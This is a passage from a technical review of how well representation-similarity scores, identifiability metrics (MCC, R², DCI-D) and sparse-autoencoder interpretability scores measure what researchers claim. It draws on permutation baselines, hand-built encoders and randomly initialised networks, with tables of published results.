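Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Platonic comparison with the same 1,024 images and captions, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each score, they correlated the language models' capability with their similarity to the vision models.

| Score | Type | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | global | 0.65 | −0.01 |
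| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | local | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | local | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that global convergence largely disappears but local convergence remains. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. Video and language models showed a similar pattern.

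The contrast is less sharp than this summary suggests. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not negligible. All 204 pairs beat the shuffled baseline at the 5% level on both global and local scores, so vision and language models do have some global similarity. However, the evidence that this similarity increases with capability weakened.

The trend in neighbour overlap was almost certain to remain after calibration. The baseline is the same for every model, so calibration shifts and rescales all the scores by nearly the same amounts, which barely affects the correlation. The result rules out width and depth as the source of the trend but provides no further evidence for it.

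Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that replaces inner products with exp(−distance²/2σ²), so that a small σ restricts it to very close inputs. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were near 1 and calibrated scores were near zero. However, two inputs at a distance of 1 get a value of only e⁻⁵⁰ at this σ, so the score ignores almost every pair of inputs and could easily miss real agreement about distances.

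### The October 2026 reply

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration may have removed the global trend. They prove that the average CKA over all shuffles is exactly √(P_A × P_B)/(n − 1), where P is the participation ratio of a layer's activations. This ratio measures effective dimension. It equals p if the activations vary equally along p directions and not at all along others. CKA's baseline therefore depends on which layers are compared, whereas neighbour overlap has the same baseline for every layer pair.

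When calibration includes a search over layers, the layer pair with the highest baseline tends to set the threshold, even if another pair has the highest real score. One layer with a very high effective dimension can therefore lower the whole model's calibrated score. Suppose a small and a large language model have best scores of 0.50 and 0.55 with the same vision model, and thresholds of 0.10 and 0.30. Their calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.36, so calibration reverses their order.

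Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA over all layers, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
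| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the largest baseline. For the last three, the researchers could predict this baseline from each model's activations alone. The trend disappeared or reversed where the baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score, and it survived in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. They had preregistered a drop for Pythia, which did not occur. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its sign if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on only three model sizes, too few for statistical significance.

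Choosing the layers in advance avoids the search. Shi and colleagues did this for the middle and last layers, and the CKA trend had the same sign before and after calibration in every family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. By their argument, the permutation p-value is still a valid test of whether any relation exists, but the calibrated maximum is a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes.

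The two papers also conflict over debiased CKA. Its average over shuffles is zero for every layer pair, so calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues measured rank correlations within model families and found that calibration changed them by 0.06 or less. Gröger and colleagues measured correlations across all models and reported a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. The difference in method does not obviously explain why a tiny adjustment would remove a whole trend.

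Preprocessing may matter even more. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping and only scaled each vector to length one, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So a routine preprocessing choice that calibration does not address can reverse the local trend that remained after calibration.

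### What neighbour overlap measures

A score can be far above its shuffled baseline and still not measure what its users think it does. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about 1% of the data, so even a "near" neighbour may have little in common with the original. In a larger pool, the nearest neighbour of a car image might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When they enlarged the pool from 1,024 to 15 million pairs, overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

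Overlap between vision and language remained stable when k stayed at 1% of the pool size as the pool grew. Similarly, with a million pairs, the Platonic trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the pool size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but not on fine detail, and that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is actually coarse.

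Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale, since ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger pool. Their measurements, on 256 to 16,384 images, suggest that scale is only part of the explanation. Each doubling of the pool reduced overlap by about a third between a vision model and a language model, by 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between language models that differed only in their random seed. Because the same change of scale affected these pairs so differently, vision and language models probably organise fine detail differently.

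The trend has also weakened for newer models. Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones' overlap worse than a flat average would have. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the local interpretation. They object that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways, since CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. To separate these differences, they built a global score that ignores distances. For each model, they connect all n inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network of n − 1 links with the smallest total length, and the score is the share of links that two models have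 in common. This score kept its trend after calibration. When they also required the shared links or neighbours to have similar lengths, the trend flattened for both the global and the local score.

A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links two models shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats neighbour overlap at k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but showed no clear trend with model size.

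### ReSi: scores against known differences

Shuffling shows what a score gives when there is no relation. To find out whether a score reflects particular differences between networks, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. It has six tests:

- **Accuracy:** do networks that differ more in accuracy get lower similarity scores?
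- **Predictions:** do networks that disagree more on individual inputs get lower scores?
- **Random labels:** does the score separate networks trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or wholly random ones?
- **Shortcuts:** does it separate networks by how reliably an artificial feature gave away the label during training?
- **Augmentation:** does it separate networks by how heavily the training data was altered, for instance to make them robust?
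- **Layers:** within one network, does similarity fall as layers get further apart?

The first two tests use the networks' outputs as the ground truth, and the other four use how Klabunde and colleagues trained or arranged the networks. The next table gives results for CKA and Jaccard similarity, a measure similar to neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined. Each column covers one network and one dataset, and higher scores are better.

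| Test | Graphs (CKA / Jaccard) | Text (CKA / Jaccard) | Images (CKA / Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.27 / 0.28 | −0.06 / 0.17 | 0.36 / −0.11 |
| Predictions | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 / 0.83 | 0.38 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.39 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Layers | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.55 |

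The accuracy, prediction and layer tests use rank correlations, on which a useless measure would score about zero. The other three use the area under a precision-recall curve, where chance performance is higher. With two groups of five networks, for example, 20 of the 45 pairs belong to the same group, so random scores would give about 0.44.

No measure performed best on every type of data. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, did best on images. Preprocessing again made a substantial difference. Two measures that differ only in how they normalise the activations gave quite different results. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the task.

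The ReSi paper acknowledges that its benchmark cannot fully control what a network learns, and that two networks with identical behaviour may still work differently inside. The benchmark also doesn't test for the problems that calibration addresses. Each test compares networks of the same architecture, and all but the layer test use only the final hidden layer. A measure could therefore rank first on ReSi and still give wider or deeper networks higher scores when their representations are no more similar.

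## Identifiability metrics against uninformative encoders

Identifiability metrics compare what a network has learned with the factors that generated its data, whereas similarity scores compare two networks with each other. Researchers can use identifiability metrics only when they know those factors, usually because they made the data themselves. Even then, the most popular metric can give random numbers a high score when there are few samples.

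### What counts as recovering the factors

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot, each from five random numbers: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. These numbers are the factors, z₁ to z_d, with d = 5. An encoder is a network that turns each image into m numbers, ẑ₁ to ẑ_m, called codes. Ideally, each factor has a code of its own.

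Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover the factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Identifiability theorems supply such assumptions, and they usually promise recovery only up to some transformation:

- **Reordering and rescaling:** each code is one factor times a constant, such as ẑ₁ = 2z₃.
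- **Reordering and reshaping:** each code is an invertible function of one factor, such as ẑ₁ = z₃³.
- **Linear mixing:** each code may be a weighted sum of several factors, but solving a set of linear equations gives the factors back. Researchers call such codes entangled.

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish learning the same codes in every training run from learning codes that align with the true factors. Two runs that learn the same mixture of factors agree perfectly, even though neither has separated them.

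### MCC, R² and DCI-D

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single codes match single factors. The researcher calculates the absolute correlation between every factor and every code, pairs each factor with a different code so that the total is as high as possible, and takes the average:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|,

where π is a way of pairing them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the metric's use to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. GT-MCC, a score for SAEs on data with known answers, is a relative of it.

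R² measures how well all the codes together predict a factor. The researcher trains a regression f_j to predict z_j from the codes, calculates

R²_j = 1 − (mean squared error of f_j)/(variance of z_j),

and averages over the factors.

DCI-D, the disentanglement score from Eastwood and Williams, measures whether each code is useful for only one factor. It also starts with regressions from codes to factors, but uses the importance r_ij of code i for predicting factor j. Dividing by the code's total importance gives shares p_ij, and the code's score is

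D_i = 1 + Σⱼ p_ij log_d p_ij.

The overall score is an average of the D_i, weighted by each code's total importance. D_i is 1 if code i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With two factors, a code whose importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 has a D_i of 0.53.

The choice of regression affects DCI-D. On the teapot images, Eastwood and Williams scored two generative models, InfoGAN and β-VAE, at 0.75 and 0.66 with a linear regression. With a random forest, which can fit nonlinear relationships, the scores were 0.91 and 0.90, so InfoGAN's lead almost disappeared. A perfect DCI-D alone doesn't establish that the codes recover the factors. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) proves that they do, up to order and sign, if there are as many codes as factors, the regression is linear, and DCI-D and two companion scores are all perfect. The companion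 scores are completeness, which checks that each factor depends on a single code, and informativeness, which measures prediction error.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC to measure recovery of individual factors and R² to measure approximate recovery.

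### Encoders built by hand

A trained encoder may score low because it learned the wrong thing or because the metric is flawed. Joshi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by writing encoders as formulas, so they knew what each one did to the factors. Some copied every factor, and others mixed, dropped or duplicated them. A control encoder, which should score about zero, returned random numbers independent of the data. A typical experiment used five factors and 1,000 samples.

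They also varied whether the factors were independent, correlated, or partly determined by one another. For an encoder that copied every factor perfectly, MCC and R² stayed near 1 in every case, but DCI-D dropped when one factor was the cube of another, because the regression could use either code to predict either factor.

### Correlated factors

Suppose two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and an encoder mixes them into ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂ and ẑ₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂. The encoder does the same thing whatever ρ is, so its score should not depend on ρ. But the correlation between each factor and its matching code is

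(1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ),

which makes MCC 0.89 for uncorrelated factors, 0.94 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. When two factors are nearly the same, a mixture of them closely resembles either one. The error is still there, and on new data without the correlation, the same encoder's MCC would be back at 0.89.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already criticised MCC for giving such mixtures a perfect score. That claim is slightly too strong, because under the formula the score reaches 1 only in the limit of perfect correlation.

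DCI-D has the opposite problem. It separated mixed codes from clean ones, but Joshi and colleagues found that it fell almost to zero under even moderate mixing. The score therefore barely distinguishes an encoder that keeps all the information in mixed form from one that keeps none.

R² was unaffected by the correlation, and they recommend it for correlated factors. However, it is stable here because it doesn't measure whether the codes are separate. A regression can undo any invertible linear mixture, so R² is close to 1 for both the mixed encoder and the clean one.

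Yao and colleagues describe a second problem with R². If z₂ = az₁ + e, where e is independent noise, a code that contains only z₁ still predicts z₂, with an R² of a²Var(z₁)/(a²Var(z₁) + Var(e)). In their simulation with three related factors, a code that had learned only the first had an R² of 0.998 for that factor, and 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two. When they mixed the other two factors into the code, its R² for them fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so anyone using these values to look for contamination would have identified the wrong code.

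T-MEX, an alternative metric, tests whether a code still depends on a factor when the other factors are held fixed, and counts the results that differ from the theory's predictions. It found an average of 0.12 mismatches out of a possible three for the clean code and 2.00 for the contaminated one.

### Dropped factors

In the next test, the encoder copied some of ten independent factors and discarded the rest. MCC was computed only over the pairs that could be matched, so it was a perfect 1 even when the encoder kept a single factor. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, to about 0.3 with three of the ten.

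Joshi and colleagues report that DCI-D fell steadily as factors disappeared, but they also prove that it approaches 1 given enough data. The way the importances are scaled may explain this conflict. Their proof assumes that no code has any importance for a discarded factor. In the version defined by Eastwood and colleagues, the importances for each factor must add up to 1, even if the regression cannot predict that factor. An encoder that keeps one factor out of ten scores 1 under the proof's assumption and 0 under Eastwood and colleagues' definition.

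An encoder can sometimes discard a factor without losing information. If z₂ = z₁³, for example, z₂ is redundant, and R² and DCI-D correctly stayed near 1 when the encoder omitted it. When the redundant factor depended on two others together, R² and DCI-D fell even though omitting it lost no information. MCC stayed at 1 whichever factors the encoder dropped, so it did not distinguish harmless omissions from harmful ones.

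Joshi and colleagues illustrate such dependence with a resistor in a circuit. Its resistance R depends on the temperature T through R = R₀(1 + αT), and the voltage V is the current I times R. Only two of these four quantities can vary freely. T and I determine the other two, as do R and V, or I and V if the current is not zero. Of the six possible pairs, only T and R cannot determine the other two.

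The circuit therefore has several equally complete sets of factors, and the score depends on which one the researcher chose. Suppose an encoder returns R and V, which loses no information about the circuit. If the researcher listed R and V as the true factors, MCC is 1. If the researcher listed T and I instead, R still matches T perfectly, but V is not proportional to I, so MCC falls below 1.

### More codes than factors

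An encoder with more codes than factors may spread one factor over several codes, sometimes for good reason. For example, an angle is circular, so a single number cannot represent it without a jump. Eastwood and Williams found that their trained models spread the teapot's horizontal angle over several codes, some of which resembled its sine and cosine.

Joshi and colleagues built encoders that split each factor across several codes. Together, the codes for each factor still determined it completely, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten. It fell because MCC matches each factor to only one code, and no single code was enough to determine the factor. DCI-D correctly stayed near 1.

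DCI-D was the misleading metric on linearly mixed codes. Its score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with 10, even though the codes were just as mixed. A researcher comparing a small encoder with a large one could mistake this rise for better separation.

R² collapsed on a third encoder, which had one curved code per factor and extra codes that combined several factors. The cause is unclear. A linear regression would probably fit curved codes poorly, but the paper describes the regression behind R² as linear in one place and nonlinear in another. All the metrics stayed stable only when the extra codes were rescaled copies of single factors.

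### The score of random codes

The random encoder knows nothing about the factors, but its MCC can be well above zero. The size of the effect follows from the matching step:

1. If a code and a factor are unrelated, their correlation over n samples is roughly a Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.
2. MCC looks for the best of m codes for each factor. The largest of m such draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations from zero.
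3. If there are many more codes than factors, the requirement to use different codes makes little difference, so the average is about √(2 log m / n).

Reporting the most similar pair of layers in two networks inflates similarity in the same way. The table gives the approximate floor for several sizes.

| Codes m | Samples n | m/n | Approximate MCC of random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
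| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.43 |

In Joshi and colleagues' formula, the MCC floor depends on the logarithm of the number of codes (m), so the number of samples (n) matters much more. Ten codes with 20 samples have a higher floor than 10,000 codes with 1,000 samples, although their m/n is 20 times smaller. The formula therefore doesn't support their simpler rule that m/n governs the inflation and that MCC is unreliable once this ratio reaches about 0.1. The floors they list for different ratios all correspond to ten codes, so the ratio changes only because n does.

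Their measured scores are also higher than the formula predicts. At m/n = 0.5, with as many codes as factors, they report an MCC of 0.83 for random codes, against a predicted 0.48. They attribute the gap to a loose approximation and to heavy tails in small samples, but this doesn't seem sufficient. With ten codes and 20 samples, the correlation between two unrelated Gaussian variables exceeds 0.44 in absolute value only 5% of the time, so the best code would typically reach about 0.42, about half the reported average of 0.83.

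Measuring the floor is therefore safer than taking it from a table or a formula. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring random codes with the same m, n and d as the real experiment. Permutation calibration would also measure the floor, and it would keep the real codes' distribution.

R² stayed near zero for random codes at every size tested, because it was calculated on held-out samples, where a fit to noise does not help prediction. DCI-D was moderately inflated when samples were scarce, because the regression gave a few codes importance by chance.

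### Valid settings instead of a ranking

Joshi and colleagues summarise the four tests as follows.

| Metric | Correlated factors | Dropped factors | Extra codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| R² | passes | partly passes | fails | passes |
| DCI-D | partly passes | partly passes | fails | partly passes |
| T-MEX | partly passes | fails | fails | partly passes |

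R² passed the most tests, but counting passes is a poor way to choose a metric, because a metric that always returned zero would pass every test except the one on dropped factors. R² also tests a weaker property than MCC. It can show that the codes contain the factors, but not that each factor has its own code, so researchers cannot use R² alone to verify a theorem's guarantee of separate codes.

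The paper specifies the settings in which each score can be interpreted. With independent factors and one code per factor, MCC, R² and DCI-D are all reliable given enough samples. MCC stabilized by about 100 samples in most settings, while DCI-D needed about 500. With more codes than factors, no single metric was reliable for every encoder, so Joshi and colleagues advise using several metrics and comparing the scores with those of an encoder that has one code per factor.

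The tests are also available as an evaluation suite. Researchers developing a new metric can run it on the same hand-built encoders, and those using an existing metric can check it at the sizes of a planned experiment. The published experiments go up to 200 codes and 20 factors, while most SAEs have far more than 200 latents. The experiments also leave out discrete factors and encoders with random outputs, and trained encoders may fail in ways that the formulas do not cover.

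Whether a score is valid depends partly on whether the encoder mixes the factors, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out. The researcher knows the numbers of codes, factors and samples and the correlations between factors in advance, but not the form of the codes. Using several metrics helps. For example, a high R² with a low DCI-D suggests the codes contain the factors in mixed form, whereas a high MCC with a low R² suggests the encoder has dropped some factors or the match is due to chance.

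## Sparse autoencoder scores with random networks and random features

Nobody knows the true factors behind a language model's activations, so researchers cannot use identifiability metrics to grade the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on those activations. They usually score each latent by how well a short description predicts when it fires. These scores can be as high for SAEs trained on a language model with random weights as for SAEs trained on a trained model. They also stay high when researchers hold parts of the SAE at or near random values, although some of the resulting features are still partly learned.

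### How a latent gets its score

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label, so language models do the work. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. Draw 200 latents at random, leaving out those that almost never fire.
2. For each latent, collect up to 15 of the texts on which it fires most strongly.
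3. Ask a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to describe what these texts have in common, for example "math expressions".
4. Assemble 100 test texts, 50 on which the latent fires at various strengths and 50 on which it does not.
5. Give a separate copy of the model the description and the test texts, and ask which texts make the latent fire.
6. Report the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 0.5.

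Researchers call this task "detection." In a variant called "fuzzing," some tokens in each text are marked, and the scoring model judges whether the latent fires on them. In an older variant, "simulation," the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and researchers correlate its predictions with the actual values.

The score depends on both the latent and its description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that this makes it hard to tell a poor latent from a good latent with a poor description, and adapts existing methods to work without descriptions. The original score also does not show whether the language model learned the concept in training or uses it to make predictions.

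### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the comparison with random weights that had exposed several saliency methods. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step 0:** the model's actual starting weights, before any training.
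- **All weights random:** Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- **Embeddings kept:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the matrix that produces its final predictions.
- **Control:** the trained weights, but with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs.

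Each SAE took as input the activations passed from one layer to the next. It had 64 latents for every activation dimension and kept only the 32 strongest for each token. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described and scored 100 latents per SAE. Heap and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scoring model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

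The random networks scored close to the trained ones at every model size, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues plot the averages without giving the numbers, but they print scores for individual latents of the largest model, two from every fourth layer. Each number in the table is an average of these scores over eight latents.

| Version | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
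|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| All weights random | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In this sample of eight latents, the random networks outscore the trained one in later layers, though a measure of learned concepts should score the trained network higher. The sample is small, but the full results for this model also show the trained network's scores falling in those layers.

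Token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activation spreads over the vocabulary, helps explain why. It is zero if the latent fires on only one token. Latents in random networks tend to fire on one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. One fired only on the "&" sign and had a perfect score, and another fired on the word "record" and scored 0.969. In the trained network, latents in deeper layers respond to more varied tokens. One with an entropy of 0.54 seemed to respond to funerals and scored 0.867. Averaging the scores therefore favours simple latents.

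Entropy alone would not be a better metric, because the control's latents also have high entropy, but combining it with the score is more informative. Heap and colleagues plotted the two values for each latent and found that in random networks the score tended to fall as entropy rose. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and a high score.

Some high scores are puzzling. For one latent in a random network, all five printed examples highlight the fragment "cou", as in "couple", yet the description "Polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.946. Either the printed examples are unrepresentative or fuzzing can give a high score to a wrong description.

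The random networks were also much closer to the trained ones than to the control on measures of reconstruction. The results held with ten times as much training data and with other dictionary sizes. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with a tiny dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed the activations much worse, but their interpretability scores were similar. Another common metric, the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when reconstructions replace its activations, cannot be compared across versions of the model because a random network predicts badly with or without the SAE.

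In the ICLR 2026 abstract, Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers treat the usual SAE metrics as "useful but insufficient proxies", run random baselines routinely and develop measures of how abstract a latent is. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks, and they tested only one model family and one text dataset. They cite two earlier studies in which random networks scored lower than trained ones. One used models of board games, where the features of interest were facts such as which piece is on which square. A random network probably does worse there because no single input token reveals such a fact.

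### What a random network preserves

The control scored at chance despite having the trained weights, while the random networks scored well without any learned layers. Their inputs differ in that a token in the random networks has the same embedding every time it occurs, even if that embedding is random, and the control removes this consistency. High scores therefore seem to depend mainly on the model preserving information about the text.

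Heap and colleagues show with a simple model how random weights can do this. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few active features plus noise, x = Dz + e, where z is a long list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + We.

The list z has not changed. The features have new directions, the columns of WD, but only a few are active at a time, so an SAE may still find them.

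Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network that included one. Before this step, data built from sparse features was much easier to reconstruct with few latents than Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller because the noise had become easier to reconstruct with few latents. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. This could help explain the reconstruction scores, but probably not the interpretability scores, because structure that arises from noise has no consistent relation to words. Heap and colleagues leave open whether creating or preserving sparse structure matters more in language models.

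On this reading, the interpretability score is working correctly. The latent for "record" fires on "record", and its description predicts where it fires. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network learned the concept.

### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this kind of error into a general statistical argument. It treats an explanation as an estimate made from a limited sample of a network's activations, and distinguishes four ways in which the estimate can fail:

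- It may vary with the data sample or the random seed.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen type may fit the network poorly.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The quantity measured may not be the one in the claim.

SAEs on random networks illustrate the last problem. The score measures whether a description predicts when a latent fires, but researchers use it to support claims about what the network learned. Scoring more latents would not fix this. The paper proposes running the whole method on many random networks and measuring how often they do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value has the same formula as in permutation calibration, with random networks in place of shuffled data.

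The paper applies this test to probes, with 100 random networks in each experiment. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. When predicting parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it comes from the embeddings.

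A third experiment shows that a finding can pass the test. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so training had added geographical information beyond what the embeddings held, though the embeddings accounted for most of the score.

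The test takes more compute for SAEs than for probes, because researchers would have to train a new SAE on every random network. Heap and colleagues' experiments took about 70 hours on one graphics card for each version of the largest Pythia model. Testing that model against 20 random networks would take about 1,400 hours, compared with about 20 hours for Pythia-160M.

Comparing with random networks also does not help when several explanations fit equally well, which the paper presents as the deeper problem. Its example is a network that copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output is still correct, so A alone appears to be the circuit. Switching off A instead makes B appear to be the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't show which is right, since both have one unit, and neither does testing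 more inputs.

A different intervention distinguishes the candidate circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both units. In large networks, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

SAEs have a similar problem, because very different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

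### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right directions. They first used artificial data whose true directions were known. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, built by adding about 20 directions from a dictionary of 3,200 random ones. To match the data, the SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

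Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the data. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest latent, and counted values above 0.8 as matches.

The experiments covered four types of SAE that differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number active for each data point, BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

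| True features | Explained variance | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally frequent | about 0.67 for the other three | 99.9% | almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Very unequal frequencies | about 0.71 for all four | 43% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, three types of sparse autoencoder explained two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true features. TopK succeeded, which shows that the problem is solvable, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on active latents. TopK also recovered features best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features.

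The 7–9% figure makes recovery look worse than it was because it counts every feature equally, however often it occurs. In that version of the test, the most common features occur in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most frequent features, so three of them may have captured about half of all feature occurrences, and TopK nearly all of them. The conclusion that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery still holds, especially given the results when all features were equally frequent.

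### Frozen features on real models

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen Encoder:** each latent responds to a fixed random direction in the activations, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder train.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the dictionary directions start at random and may move, but only as long as their cosine with the starting direction is at least 0.8. The encoder trains normally.

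They trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and measured reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the latents whose activity best separates texts with a concept from those without it, and predicts the concept from one or five of them. Causal editing tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing related ones. For example, after an edit to the latents for "Paris", the model should place the city in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the target fact and preserving the others.

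The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

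The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88. JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results. Among these, the Frozen Decoder explained 0.58 of the variance and the Frozen Encoder 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE.

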